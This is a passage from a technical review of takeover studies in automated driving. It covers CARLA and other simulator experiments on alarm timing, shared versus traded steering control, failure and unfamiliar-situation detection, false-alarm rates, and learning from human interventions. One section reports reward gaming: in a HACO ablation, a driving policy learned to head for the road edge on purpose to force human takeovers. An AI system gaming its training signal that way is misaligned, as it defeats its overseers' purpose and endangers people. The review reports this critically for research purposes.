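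Repeated failures probably also make the benefit of a warning look too small, because a driver who is waiting for trouble gains less from a request. The benefit could also look too large, because participants who have just received requests in one condition may keep waiting for them in the next. Gallouin and colleagues gave drivers two short practice drives before each condition to explain how it worked, which should reduce the second bias but makes the first worse.

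Practice in a laboratory also differs from experience on the road because participants mostly see the system fail, which teaches them to be suspicious, while owners mostly see it work. An experiment with many failures can therefore show that drivers improve with practice even if owning the car makes them slower to notice an error.

A first-exposure design avoids the problem by using only the first critical event each driver meets. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues used this design to estimate the gain for manual driving. They pooled the first braking events from five studies, with 132 drivers in total, because no single experiment had enough surprised drivers in a range of situations. Average braking times ranged from 1.04 seconds, when drivers were following 1.3 seconds behind a car that braked hard, to 3.32 seconds, when following 5 seconds behind. The fitted model explained 77 per cent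 of the variation between the five averages.

Pooling the five studies makes the sample larger, but they differed in vehicle (car or truck), simulator and drivers, so some of the variation may be unrelated to the braking event. All of the drivers were driving manually. Their responses show how people brake when surprised, but measuring the effect of automation requires another experiment.

The alternative is to test each driver only once and recruit many more people. If the French researchers had kept only each driver's first takeover and divided the drivers equally among the conditions, they would have had ten takeovers per condition. At the collision rates they observed, they would have seen about three collisions without a takeover request and one or two with it, far too few to show a difference. To distinguish a 30 per cent collision rate from a 15 per cent one, by the usual statistical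 standards, an experiment with one failure per driver needs about 120 drivers in each group. At half an hour each, those 240 drivers would occupy the simulator for 120 hours, about as long as the whole French experiment, but would produce only 240 takeovers in two conditions, compared with 630 in four.

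## Experiments with human drivers in CARLA

The three CARLA experiments described here had 7, 41 and 24 drivers, far fewer than the about 240 needed if each driver experiences only one failure. To collect more data, the researchers put each driver through 8 to 32 events, so the drivers were seldom surprised. The results are therefore more useful for showing how people take over, and how a car might help them, than for estimating how often an unsuspecting driver would fail.

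### An alarm three seconds before a pedestrian

Nagy, Drexler and colleagues, in *Situation Awareness at Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, connected CARLA to the console of a da Vinci surgical robot. A surgeon normally looks into the console's hooded display and guides the instruments with two hand controllers. The researchers fixed printed segments of a steering wheel to the controllers, added sensors to the foot pedals and showed the road in the display. Drivers could see the road only with their heads in the display, and a light barrier recorded when they looked in. With ordinary screens, a researcher cannot be sure how much a distracted driver has glimpsed.

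Seven people each practised for one minute and then completed eight drives. While the car drove itself, they typed a text message on a phone. After 40 to 60 seconds an alarm sounded, 3 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian. The pedestrian stepped into the road from behind a vending machine in four of the drives and stayed on the pavement in the other four. The drivers knew that needless braking would count against them.

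The car stopped steering the moment the alarm sounded, so it was already drifting out of its lane when drivers looked up. Drivers' average takeover times ranged from 1.6 to 3.2 seconds. At 50 km/h, a driver who brakes after 2 seconds has 1 second left and must brake at 6.9 m/s² to stop in time. A driver who brakes after 2.4 seconds would need 11.6 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

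Over the eight drives, takeover times fell slightly and drivers answered questions about their surroundings more accurately. Nagy and colleagues suggest that the drivers' situation awareness improved. Practice is a simpler explanation. All seven drivers met the same events in the same order at the same place on the map, and after the first drive they knew what sort of questions to expect.

The drivers also rated their own reactions, but their ratings did not match their speed well. The fastest driver was the most satisfied, but the two slowest were also satisfied, and the other four rated themselves low although they were fairly quick. With only seven drivers, this is weak evidence.

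Nagy and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to real driving because the takeover times agree with the literature. This agreement is weak evidence about real driving, because the range they cite, 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, also comes from a simulator, Eriksson and Stanton's, and is wide enough to fit almost any result.

### A fast takeover that ended in a crash

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tongji University in Shanghai, used better equipment and included many more takeovers. The 41 participants, all from a local university, sat in the cockpit of a BYD Han, a production car, facing a curved screen, and CARLA 0.9.15 simulated the traffic. The car was travelling at 100 km/h when it issued a takeover request because roadworks blocked the leftmost lane. The driver had to slow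 down and merge right into traffic moving at about 80 km/h, with a time budget of 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds. Before the request, drivers watched the road, watched a video, played a game on a phone or read a book.

Each person took over 32 times, which gave 1,312 takeovers. Sun and colleagues analysed 200 that ended in a collision, which they say were about 57.3 per cent of all the collisions. That implies about 349 collisions, so roughly 27 per cent of the takeovers ended in a crash. This is a very high rate for rested young drivers who had practised for 15 minutes and knew that a request was coming. The shorter time budgets probably explain part of it, but Sun and colleagues do not give a separate rate for each budget.

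In one crash, the driver had a time budget of 8 seconds and braked after about 1 second, which would count as an excellent takeover time in most experiments. The car was then about 190 metres from the roadworks. After another 100 metres the driver began to change lane, and 9.4 seconds after the takeover the car collided with one coming up from behind in the next lane. It had averaged 56 km/h over the 145 metres since the takeover, so the driver was moving into much faster traffic. The driver needed to be more aware of the traffic behind and to accelerate harder; reacting sooner would not have helped.

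The aim of the study was to predict such crashes early enough for the car to assist. The model treats the driver as someone who tries to drive well under three limits:

- The driver misjudges the distance to other vehicles, with larger errors at longer range.
- The driver gives extra weight to anything that looms ahead.
- The driver's actions take effect after a delay of up to 2 seconds.

For a vehicle at distance *r*, the error has a standard deviation of

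σ(*r*) = √(σ₀² + (*kr*)²)

up to a maximum σ(max), which it reaches at 150 metres. If σ₀ is 0.5 metres and the maximum is 3 metres, the driver typically misjudges a car 20 metres away by 0.6 metres and a car 100 metres away by 2.0 metres.

A program learned by trial and error to drive under many combinations of these limits in a different simulator, MetaDrive. During a takeover, the software estimates which limits fit the person at the wheel, using a technique called a particle filter. It keeps 20 guesses. Every tenth of a second, it simulates the last half second of driving with each guess and gives more weight to those that reproduce what the car did. It then uses the weighted average of the guesses to simulate the next 3 seconds and flags any collision in that simulation.

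The table shows the share of the 200 crashes that each method flagged in time.

| Method | At least 0.5 s before | At least 1 s before | At least 2 s before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that adapts the driver's limits | 89.5% | 80.5% | 58.5% |
| Trained driver without these limits | 41.5% | 12.0% | 0.0% |
| Every car keeps its speed and direction | 22.0% | 19.5% | 15.0% |

The program learned in MetaDrive, not from these drivers, so it cannot have memorised their crashes, which makes the comparison between the methods fairly convincing. But all of the 200 takeovers used for the score ended in a collision, so a device that warned at every takeover would also have scored close to 100 per cent. Sun and colleagues report no rate of false alarms. If the model also flagged 10 per cent of the safe takeovers, about a quarter of its warnings in this experiment would be false. If only one takeover in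 a thousand ended in a crash, more than 99 per cent of its warnings would be false.

Sun and colleagues also checked the inferred limits against eye tracking. The model inferred episodes of unusually poor distance perception, and on average more than three quarters of them overlapped with an episode of abnormal gaze. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because any overlap counted as a match and the criteria for abnormal gaze were generous. Under one criterion alone, about 35 per cent of the recording counted as abnormal, so many matches would occur by chance.

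### Requests that adapt to the driver

The Shanghai model would adapt the help drivers get after they take over, but a car could also adapt the takeover request itself. Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, looked for rules to do this in two experiments with OpenDS, another driving simulator. In one, 29 people had 7 seconds to avoid hazards such as a crash or a police operation. The request appeared on a head-up display in the driver's line of sight or on a head-down display, a tablet beside the wheel. In the other experiment, 37 people had 4, 8 or 12 seconds before the automation switched off, with no hazard on the road.

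Based on their results, Gomaa and colleagues propose longer time budgets and a head-up display for harmless takeovers in complex surroundings, and shorter budgets and a head-down display for hazards in simple surroundings. The advice about shorter budgets is hard to accept because neither experiment varied the budget before a hazard. With no hazard ahead, some drivers waited until the budget ran out, so their response times partly reflect a lack of urgency.

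The two experiments also defined "complex" differently. The experiment on time budgets classed the city as complex because it had more traffic and more to look at, while the experiment on displays classed the countryside as complex because cars drove faster there. A rule based on both experiments could therefore give a car contradictory instructions on the same street.

Neither experiment included a request that adapted to the driver, and Liang and colleagues tested their adaptive time budget only by calculation. A proper test would give some drivers an adaptive request and others a fixed one with the same average time budget. Otherwise, an adaptive system could look better just because it allows more time.

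### How two parties steer one wheel

In the experiments so far, control passed instantly from the car to the driver, which is known as traded control. The alternative is shared control, in which the driver and the automation both act on the car, either throughout the drive or for a while after the takeover. Shared control is called haptic when both act through forces on the steering wheel.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared haptic shared control with traded control in CARLA. The relevant quantity is torque, the turning force on the wheel, in newton metres (N·m). With haptic shared control, the two torques add up:

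*T*(wheel) = *T*(driver) + *T*(automation)

With traded control, a factor *a* scales the automation's torque:

*T*(wheel) = *T*(driver) + *a* × *T*(automation)

The factor is 1 while the car drives itself. It drops to 0 once the driver's torque passes 0.2 N·m and starts to rise again only after the torque has stayed below that threshold for more than a second. On a steering wheel 36 cm across, 0.2 N·m is a force of about 1.1 newtons at the rim, roughly the weight of a small apple.

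Suppose the automation has failed to detect a motorcycle and pulls the wheel to the right with 1.5 N·m, while the driver pulls to the left with 1 N·m. Under shared control, 0.5 N·m to the right remains. The car still turns towards the motorcycle, though more slowly, and the driver has to pull with more than 1.5 N·m to turn the car away. The advantage is that the driver can feel through the wheel which way the automation is steering from the start. Under traded control, the automation immediately stops applying torque, and the driver's full 1 N·m acts to the left. This sudden loss of resistance may make a driver who was pulling hard swerve. If the driver relaxes too soon, the automation returns to its earlier path.

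### Shared and traded control compared

George and colleagues recruited 24 students and researchers, aged 23 to 36, from Delft University of Technology. The participants wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel with precise force feedback. The car kept to 50 km/h on a rural two-way road, and the drivers could only steer. In each drive they overtook nine slower vehicles, moving into the opposite lane between oncoming cars. Each person drove once manually and then four times with each mode, in random order. In every automated drive, the car failed to detect one motorcycle and steered towards it without warning.

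The researchers report differences in standard deviations, which show how large an effect is compared with the usual variation in that measure.

| Measure | Under shared control | Size of the difference | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | Shorter | 1.33 | < 0.001 |
| Number of interventions | More | 1.37 | < 0.001 |
| Driver's highest torque | Lower | 0.57 | < 0.001 |
| Minimum time to collision | Longer | 0.35 | 0.03 |

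They found no significant difference in how strongly the driver and the automation opposed each other, how smoothly the car moved, how often drivers reversed the steering, or how far they departed from the automation's path.

These results favour shared control, but the two largest differences are hard to interpret. The researchers measured reaction time up to the moment the driver began to push against the automation under shared control, but up to the moment the automation lost its authority under traded control. They counted interventions in correspondingly different ways. The minimum time to collision was measured the same way in both modes, so it is better evidence on safety, but it is also the weakest result. Even if no real differences existed, about a fifth of experiments with eight independent comparisons would produce at least one with *p* ≤ 0.03.

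Drivers in this experiment also expected failures, because they had heard that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions, and it then failed about once every two minutes. In a reliable car, shared control might help more, because it keeps drivers' hands busy when there is nothing to correct, or less, if drivers learn to let the wheel guide them. George and colleagues call for longer studies to follow such changes.

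In *How simulators are solving the challenge of control handovers*, de Vries (2021) describes another Delft experiment, run in a simulator made by Cruden, on what happens after a takeover request. Thirty drivers travelling at 100 km/h had to change lane because of a stopped vehicle. In some takeovers the automation switched off completely, and in others it weakened to a lane-keeping aid. With the aid, drivers swerved less and kept a larger longitudinal distance from the stopped vehicle, but passed it with less room at the side. Reaction times and questionnaire answers did not differ between the two kinds of takeover. Less swerving would be expected if the aid dampens the overcorrection that Bainbridge predicted, and the same damping may have caused the smaller gap at the side.

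### Who finds sharing demanding

Drivers can also find it more work to share control with the car than to have full control. This finding comes mainly from *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2021), a study that used the commercial simulator SCANeR with a consumer steering wheel and pedals. The 32 drivers, aged 22 to 34, followed a car that braked as hard as a car can, either at the moment of the takeover request or 1 second later. Drivers had full control after some requests, while after others their own car averaged their inputs with those of an experienced driver, recorded earlier at the same point of the route.

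Averaging differs from adding torques in that the driver feels no opposing force. If the driver turns the wheel by 10 degrees where the recorded driver kept it straight, the car responds as if the wheel had turned 5 degrees. Braking in an emergency may likewise have only half the expected effect if the recorded driver was not braking there. The driver has to discover this and press harder.

On average, shared control still increased the minimum time to collision, with the extra second (*p* = 0.024) and without it (*p* = 0.044). Drivers generally braked later, perhaps because they counted on the car's help. When the car ahead braked at the moment of the request, the benefit varied more between drivers, and several crashed under shared control. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse results to higher mental workload and recommend training.

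The evidence for this explanation comes from a single driver. With no extra second, 26 drivers did more than 0.2 seconds better under shared control, five did about equally well, and one did worse. That driver's workload rating was 18.67 points higher under shared control, compared with average increases of 6.13 points among the five and 0.19 among the 26.

Some drivers may still have found shared control more demanding. The changes in workload among the 26 had a standard deviation of 13.18 points. If they followed a bell curve, about half the drivers reported more effort with shared control, and about four reported an increase of at least 13 points. But all 26 had a larger margin from the car ahead. So the experiment supports the claim that shared control is tiring for some drivers much more strongly than the claim that it makes them less safe.

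Participants in George and colleagues' experiment described burdens of both traded and shared control. Several found it hard to readjust after the abrupt switches of traded control, and one found its forces more invasive than those of shared control. Another comment was that shared control forced the driver into certain moves. The effort of sharing control probably depends a good deal on how strongly the automation pulls and how often it is wrong, but neither experiment varied these factors.

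### Feeling in control

The main purpose of the Delft experiment in CARLA was to measure meaningful human control, a standard from the ethics of automation with two conditions. The system must respond to the reasons of the people concerned, such as a driver's wish to leave room for a motorcycle, and it must be possible to trace responsibility for its actions to at least one person. Philosophers have discussed the idea mostly in the abstract. George and colleagues measured it with ratings from 1 to 10 that drivers gave after each drive, including whether they felt in sufficient control, whether the car had understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible.

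They then tested 15 predicted links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt understood (a slope of −0.34 standard deviations, *p* = 0.001). But the car followed a path recorded in advance, whatever the driver did. A manufacturer could therefore make drivers feel understood just by softening the steering, without making the car any better at responding to them.

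Contrary to the prediction, drivers who reacted later to the failure felt more in control (0.24, *p* = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may give drivers a stronger impression of having done something. Whatever the cause, this result counts against using drivers' own sense of control as a measure of safety.

Drivers rated their responsibility high in both modes. Telling people they are responsible seems to be enough to make them feel responsible, even when the design makes that responsibility harder to meet. The driver of a Level 2 car may therefore sincerely accept the blame for a crash that few people could have prevented in the same situation.

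### Small samples and open code

The three CARLA experiments had 72 drivers in total. The two that report ages recruited at universities and had nobody over 36. Earlier experiments suggest that younger and older drivers may take over equally fast, but they may not cope equally well with a headset, an unfamiliar steering force or a merge into dense traffic. Research on remote driving has similar gaps. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for an operator to control automated vehicles remotely at roadworks, but it had 23 rather young participants and left out the delay in the connection. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h is 2.8 metres ahead of where the operator sees it.

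The apparatus was better than CARLA's reputation as a desktop tool might suggest, but it varied so much that the results are hard to compare. One group of drivers sat in a real cockpit, another wore headsets and could not brake, and the third steered with a surgeon's controls. The way drivers took over also varied. In Shanghai, only the brake pedal switched the automation off. None of the three experiments repeats another, so each result comes from one laboratory and one scenario. The best-supported finding is that shared control has some advantage over traded control, which experiments in three different simulators found. But each of those experiments tested only one design of shared control, and the designs differed.

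Open code makes these weaknesses easier to fix than with commercial simulators. Nagy and colleagues and Sun and colleagues published their software, and George and colleagues published their data and analysis scripts. Without recruiting new drivers, anyone can now recalculate the Delft reaction times with the same stopping point for both modes, which would show how much of the large difference remains. The Shanghai group could also run its model on the roughly 960 takeovers that ended without a collision, again without new drivers, and report how often the model raises a false alarm. With extensions such as the one by Rebling and colleagues, several laboratories could run the same scenario and pool their participants, which is probably the most realistic way to reach 240 people who each experience a single failure.

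## Software experiments in CARLA on unfamiliar situations and human intervention

In the experiments described so far, the researchers decided when the alarm would sound. In a real car, the software has to trigger it, and can do so only if it detects that it is about to fail. Researchers can test this ability in CARLA without recruiting human drivers, so one laboratory can run hundreds of drives. Related experiments have a person take over from software that is still learning, and train the software on those takeovers.

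### How software might detect an unfamiliar situation

Driving software that has learned from examples produces a steering angle whatever its cameras show. Software trained only on examples from a town with right-angled junctions will still steer at a roundabout, and no one can tell from the steering angle that it is a guess. The software's own confidence, which Mihaylova and colleagues' toolkit uses to trigger takeover requests, is also an unreliable sign. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes networks that give spurious labels to unfamiliar objects in an image. Such a network could label a fallen mattress as road.

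One alternative is to train several models on the same task and compare their outputs. On familiar roads the outputs should be similar, because the models learned from similar examples. On unfamiliar roads each model has to extrapolate, and the outputs tend to differ. However, models with the same design and similar training data can produce the same wrong output.

Another approach uses a statistical model that learns what camera images or lidar scans normally look like. The software raises an alarm when the estimated probability of the current input falls below a threshold. But an unlikely object may be harmless. A mailbox is as unfamiliar on the pavement as in the middle of the lane, so an alarm based on unfamiliarity alone would sound for both. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) therefore also divides objects into harmful and harmless. It placed 11 unfamiliar objects in CARLA, including a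 hay bale, a mailbox and a shopping bag. Of the familiar objects in its training data, only about 1 in 18 was harmful. An alarm based on unfamiliarity can also miss dangers, because an ordinary car pulling out of a side street looks familiar.

Researchers can also train a second model to predict the failures of the first. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018) tried this early on in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, using recordings of real driving in Switzerland. They divided about 150,000 video sequences into three equal parts and trained a model on one part to predict the human driver's speed and steering. They then ran that model on another part, noted its errors, and trained a second network to predict such errors up to 2 seconds ahead. The second network needs separate data because a model makes unusually few errors on the examples it was trained on. The remaining part was kept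 for testing.

Hecker and colleagues then calculated what would happen if a human drove for the 10 per cent of the time that looked riskiest. They compared this with handing over the same amount of driving at regular intervals. When they defined a failure as an error of at least 10 degrees in steering wheel angle or 5 km/h in speed, the gain in safety was 52.5 per cent. With stricter limits of 5 degrees and 2 km/h, it was only 6.9 per cent, possibly because small errors are mostly noise.

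These "failures" were only differences from what the human driver did. The model did not know the route, so a safe left turn counted as a failure if the driver had turned right. The model also never controlled a car, so the recordings cannot show which of its errors would have led to a crash. In a simulator, the software's mistakes change what happens next, so researchers can see which ones lead to a crash.

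### Roundabouts, hills and an ensemble

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, built CARNOVEL, a set of CARLA tests of unfamiliar situations. All the software they compared had learned from CARLA's scripted autopilot in a single town. It then had to drive routes with roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles, none of which had appeared in training, and routes through a busy town. Two of the methods could complete nearly all the routes of an established CARLA test when moved from one simple town to another, but they completed only 8 and 20 per cent of CARNOVEL's roundabout routes.

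Filos and colleagues proposed a method called robust imitative planning. It uses an ensemble, meaning several models trained for the same task. Each model *k* estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a possible path *y* in the scene *x*, written *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*). The disagreement about a path is the variance of the logarithms of these estimates:

*u*(*y*) = Var[log *q*ₖ(*y*|*x*)]

The table gives invented scores for three paths at a roundabout. A score closer to zero means the model assigns the path a higher likelihood.

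| Path | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −2 | −12 | −5.0 | −12 | 24.7 |
| Sharp turn | −8 | −1 | −2 | −3.7 | −8 | 9.6 |
| Slow curve | −4 | −4 | −5 | −4.3 | −5 | 0.2 |

Software that relied on model 1 alone would drive over the island. Software that averaged the models' scores would choose the sharp turn. The most cautious version judges every path by its worst score and chooses the slow curve, which is not very unlikely under any model. The full method also favours paths that lead towards the destination.

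These are the success rates on CARNOVEL, where success means reaching the destination without an infraction. Each figure comes from 40 to 110 drives.

| Method | Unusual turns | Busy town | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model of the same general type | 74% | 47% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 65% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 63% | 88% | 42% |
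| Other software, given the simulator's exact data | 3% | 65% | 5% | 0% |

The ensemble clearly completed more drives than the single model. The software in the last row did not have to recognise anything from camera images, yet it failed on every roundabout. Better sensors would not have helped, because the software had never learned what to do there. Even the best ensemble failed on more than half of its roundabout drives, so it would still need a reliable way to call for a driver.

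To see whether disagreement could warn of a crash, Filos and colleagues collected, for each method, 50 scenes that ended in a crash and examined the uncertainty 4 seconds earlier. The ensemble's disagreement was a useful indicator of the coming crash, but the single model's estimate of the likelihood of its own path was not.

In a variant of the method, the software asks an expert for help when disagreement exceeds a threshold. It follows the expert's path instead of its own, stores that path and updates its models. On the hardest CARNOVEL tasks, the success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations. Filos and colleagues write of asking "the human driver", but in the experiment the expert was CARLA's autopilot. They also warn that the variant learns inefficiently and can forget earlier skills, so a car that has learned to handle roundabouts might get worse at ordinary junctions.

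### Newer tests

CARNOVEL cannot separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, because a roundabout may be harder than a right-angled junction even for software trained on both. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a newer CARLA benchmark, addresses this with pairs of routes that have the same location and traffic, where only one route contains the unfamiliar element. If the software completes 80 per cent of the familiar routes and 50 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, the 30-point difference is the effect of unfamiliarity. The benchmark scores the driving itself, so failing to recognise an object lowers the score only if the car drives worse as a result.

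*Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) continues Hecker and colleagues' approach with real failures in CARLA. It uses the internal representations of the road and traffic in three existing, unmodified driving models to predict collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. The models drive a benchmark of 220 routes, so the predictor learns from failures that each model caused itself. When averaging lead time, the paper counts a missed failure as a warning of zero seconds. If a detector warns 2 seconds before one failure, 1 second before another and misses a third, its average lead time is 1 second. Leaving out the miss would inflate the average to 1.5 seconds.

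The experiment is a much better test of failure prediction than Hecker and colleagues' work eight years earlier, but its standard prediction window is the same, at 2 seconds.

In *BATON* (2026), which used data from real roads, the best model for predicting takeovers caught only 28 per cent of them at one false alarm per hour of driving. The paper also examined openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system that predicts its own disengagements, and concluded that these predictions leave most of the task unsolved, although that comparison had only five test routes.

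*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) reports similar difficulties. With a strict threshold, its model detected 102 of 308 disengagements (33 per cent) and flagged 2.3 per cent of the stretches of driving without one. With a looser threshold, it detected 57 per cent of disengagements but flagged 10 per cent of the stretches without one.

Both papers predict what the driver will do, which is a different task from predicting a software failure. Drivers also take over because they want to overtake or leave the motorway, which no measure of the software's uncertainty could reveal. The low detection rates therefore don't show that software failures would be equally hard to predict. The results also illustrate why a detection rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

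### A hundred false alarms for each danger

The earlier false-alarm example assumed one hazard in a thousand checks, but dangers on the road may be rarer. To use invented figures again, if 1 moment in 10,000 is dangerous, and a detector catches 95 per cent of the dangerous moments and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real danger.

In general, if a share *p* of moments is dangerous and the detector flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then

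false alarms per danger = *f*(1 − *p*)/*p*

In the next table, *p* is still 1 in 10,000 and the detection rate is still 95 per cent. Each moment counts as one second, and each flagged second counts as a separate alarm.

| Safe moments flagged | False alarms per danger | Share of alarms that are real | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.9% | 100 seconds |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9% | 17 minutes |
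| 0.01% | 1 | 49% | 2.8 hours |

With *f* at 1 per cent, catching every danger would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 0.9 to 1.0 per cent. Engineers therefore have to reduce the false alarms, usually by raising the threshold, which makes the detector miss more dangers or detect them later. Filos and colleagues suggest setting the threshold by the share of dangers that the detector may miss. This does not limit the number of false alarms, so a driver could receive one every couple of minutes.

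Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce false alarms. If their errors were independent, two detectors like the one above would jointly flag only 0.01 per cent of safe moments and still catch 90 per cent of dangers. But strange, harmless scenes would probably mislead both, so the real improvement would be smaller. False alarms may also come in bursts. If each harmless scene triggers a single detector for 5 seconds, and the car treats this as one alarm, the driver gets a false alarm every 500 seconds instead of every 100.

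A benchmark made up largely of dangerous scenes hides the problem of false alarms. If half of the scenes in a test end in failure, 99 per cent of the same detector's alarms are real. A test of unfamiliar situations should therefore include many hours of uneventful driving, preferably with harmless oddities such as the mailbox on the pavement. CARLA is well suited to this because it can simulate those hours without a human participant.

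### A warning the driver cannot use

Even a correct alarm can come too late, because a detector that predicts 2 seconds ahead gives the driver at most 2 seconds to act. The table shows the braking needed to stop from 50 km/h before reaching a stationary obstacle, for a car that brakes by itself and for two drivers. One driver is a supervisor who takes 1.01 seconds to respond, the average with a takeover request in the French experiment. The other takes 2.72 seconds, the average across earlier experiments.

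| Warning before impact | Distance | Car brakes at once | Supervisor, 1.01 s | Average driver, 2.72 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 14 m | 6.9 m/s² | Too late | Too late |
| 2 s | 28 m | 3.5 m/s² | 7.0 m/s² | Too late |
| 4 s | 56 m | 1.7 m/s² | 2.3 m/s² | 5.4 m/s² |
| 7 s | 97 m | 1.0 m/s² | 1.2 m/s² | 1.6 m/s² |

Drivers respond faster when they have less time, so some of those in the last column might still manage to brake, but they would have almost no chance to check the traffic. Filos and colleagues chose 4 seconds based on research into drivers' reaction times. This is more realistic than 2 seconds but still short for a Level 3 driver who is watching a film.

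The warning times in the road data are hard to compare with those in this table because they are measured to the driver's takeover, not to an impact. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, the median lead at the strict threshold was 1 second, and only 20 per cent of disengagements had a warning at least 1 second ahead. A warning 1 second before the driver would have taken over anyway may add little. *BATON* reports a median lead of 3 seconds for the takeovers its model detected, but 3 seconds was also the longest lead it allowed.

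A 2-second prediction is therefore more useful for automatic braking than for alerting the driver. The car could start to slow gently at a low level of uncertainty and request a takeover only at a higher one. A false alarm would then usually delay the trip by a few seconds instead of interrupting the driver, although unnecessary braking also creates a risk for the car behind. Slowing down suits obstacles and confusing junctions better than a steering failure, which requires more than braking.

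### Learning from a person who takes over

If software cannot reliably tell when it needs help, a person can decide when to step in during training. In these experiments, the person watches a simulated car and takes over when it errs. The software learns from both when the person takes over and how they then drive.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, developed a method of this kind, known as HACO. They tested it mainly in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator than CARLA that generates new roads automatically. It works as follows:

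1. The software chooses a steering and acceleration command at every step, while the person watches with both hands on a steering wheel.
2. If the car is heading for danger or driving badly, the person presses a paddle and drives.
3. The computer records the person's command and the one that the software would have given.
4. The software learns to value the person's command above its own, and to avoid commands that lead to a takeover.

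The last part of step 4 was essential. In a test without it, the software learned to drive straight for the edge of the road, because its calculations gave human driving a high value and the surest way to get it was to force the person to take over. When tested without a person, that version never reached its destination.

The penalty for causing a takeover also has to allow for the person's reaction time. By the time the person presses the paddle, the software may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed penalty would then punish the correction. Li and colleagues instead compare the software's command *a* with the person's command *h* at the first step of the takeover:

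penalty = 1 − (*a* · *h*)/(|*a*| |*h*|)

This penalty is 0 if the software's and the person's commands point in the same direction and 2 if they are opposite. With a fixed penalty, the car learned to stay at its starting point. However, the formula ignores the strength of a command. If the software brakes lightly and the person brakes as hard as possible, with the wheel straight in both cases, the penalty is zero, so the software can learn to brake harder only from the other part of step 4.

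*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes PVP, a simpler successor from 2023. During a takeover, PVP gives the person's command a value of +1 and the software's command −1. It then spreads these values backwards in time, so that a command gets a high value if it leads to situations where a good command is available. With the discount factor of 0.99 that HACO uses, a value of 1 would shrink to 0.90 ten steps earlier and to 0.37 a hundred steps earlier. Removing this backward spread reduced the success rate in MetaDrive from 86 to 22 per cent.

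PVP also draws half of each training batch from the moments when the person was driving. Without this, brief but important demonstrations, such as how to pull away at the start, would rarely be sampled from among the thousands of steps of the software's own driving.

The table compares the results in MetaDrive. The success rates come from tests without a person, on roads not used in training.

| Experiment | Method | Training steps | Steps driven by the person | Crashes in training | Success |
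|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trial and error, no person | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,768 | 82% |
| Li and colleagues | HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% |
| Peng and colleagues | HACO | 40,000 | 19,200 | 130 | 14% |
| Peng and colleagues | PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% |

A person can evidently prevent most of the crashes that learning by trial and error would cause. In Li and colleagues' training, the person drove for roughly 14 of about 50 minutes. But a drive counts as a "success" if the car reaches its destination, even if it hits a traffic cone on the way. In the tests, the HACO car averaged 0.79 crashes per drive and the PVP car 0.90, and neither rate would be acceptable on a road.

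HACO's fall from 83 to 14 per cent is harder to explain. The two papers share three authors, so the cause is unlikely to be a mistake by a team unfamiliar with the method. The later comparison used a keyboard instead of a steering wheel, and probably a different person. Because people's time is scarce, the researchers ran HACO three times for the first result and apparently only once for the second, and a comparison based on one run per method cannot show which method is better. Whatever the cause, the result of such training seems to depend heavily on who teaches the software and with what controls. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, a person who intervened less often, but for longer, produced a success rate of only 40 per cent.

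In CARLA, HACO learned in one town for 10 minutes and then completed 35 per cent of its drives in another. Software that learned by trial and error from a reward had the same success rate after 500,000 steps, compared with 8,000 for HACO, and committed about seven times as many safety violations in the test. In another comparison, PVP reached a success rate of 73 per cent after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them driven by a person, and HACO reached 40 per cent. But Peng and colleagues tested the software in the town where it had trained and reported the best of its saved versions, so the 73 per cent is not evidence that PVP could handle an unfamiliar situation.

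The software in both CARLA experiments also received a picture of the road from above instead of a camera view. It therefore could not make errors such as mistaking a white lorry for the sky, which is how many silent failures begin. *Fail2Drive* describes how research has since moved towards software that drives directly from sensor data, including models that also process language. A good next experiment would train one of these models on a person's takeovers and test it on *Fail2Drive*'s paired routes. If the success rate rose only on the familiar routes, the training would have improved the software's ordinary driving but not its ability to handle the unexpected.

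### Real people and scripted experts

These studies all use human intervention as a remedy for the software's limits, but only two of them involved people who took over.

| Study | Who corrects the software | What decides the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Hecker and colleagues | Nobody; recordings of human driving serve as the standard | A second model |
| Filos and colleagues | CARLA's scripted autopilot | Disagreement among the models |
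| Li and colleagues | A person with a steering wheel | The person's judgement |
| Peng and colleagues | Five people with a wheel, gamepad or keyboard | The person's judgement |

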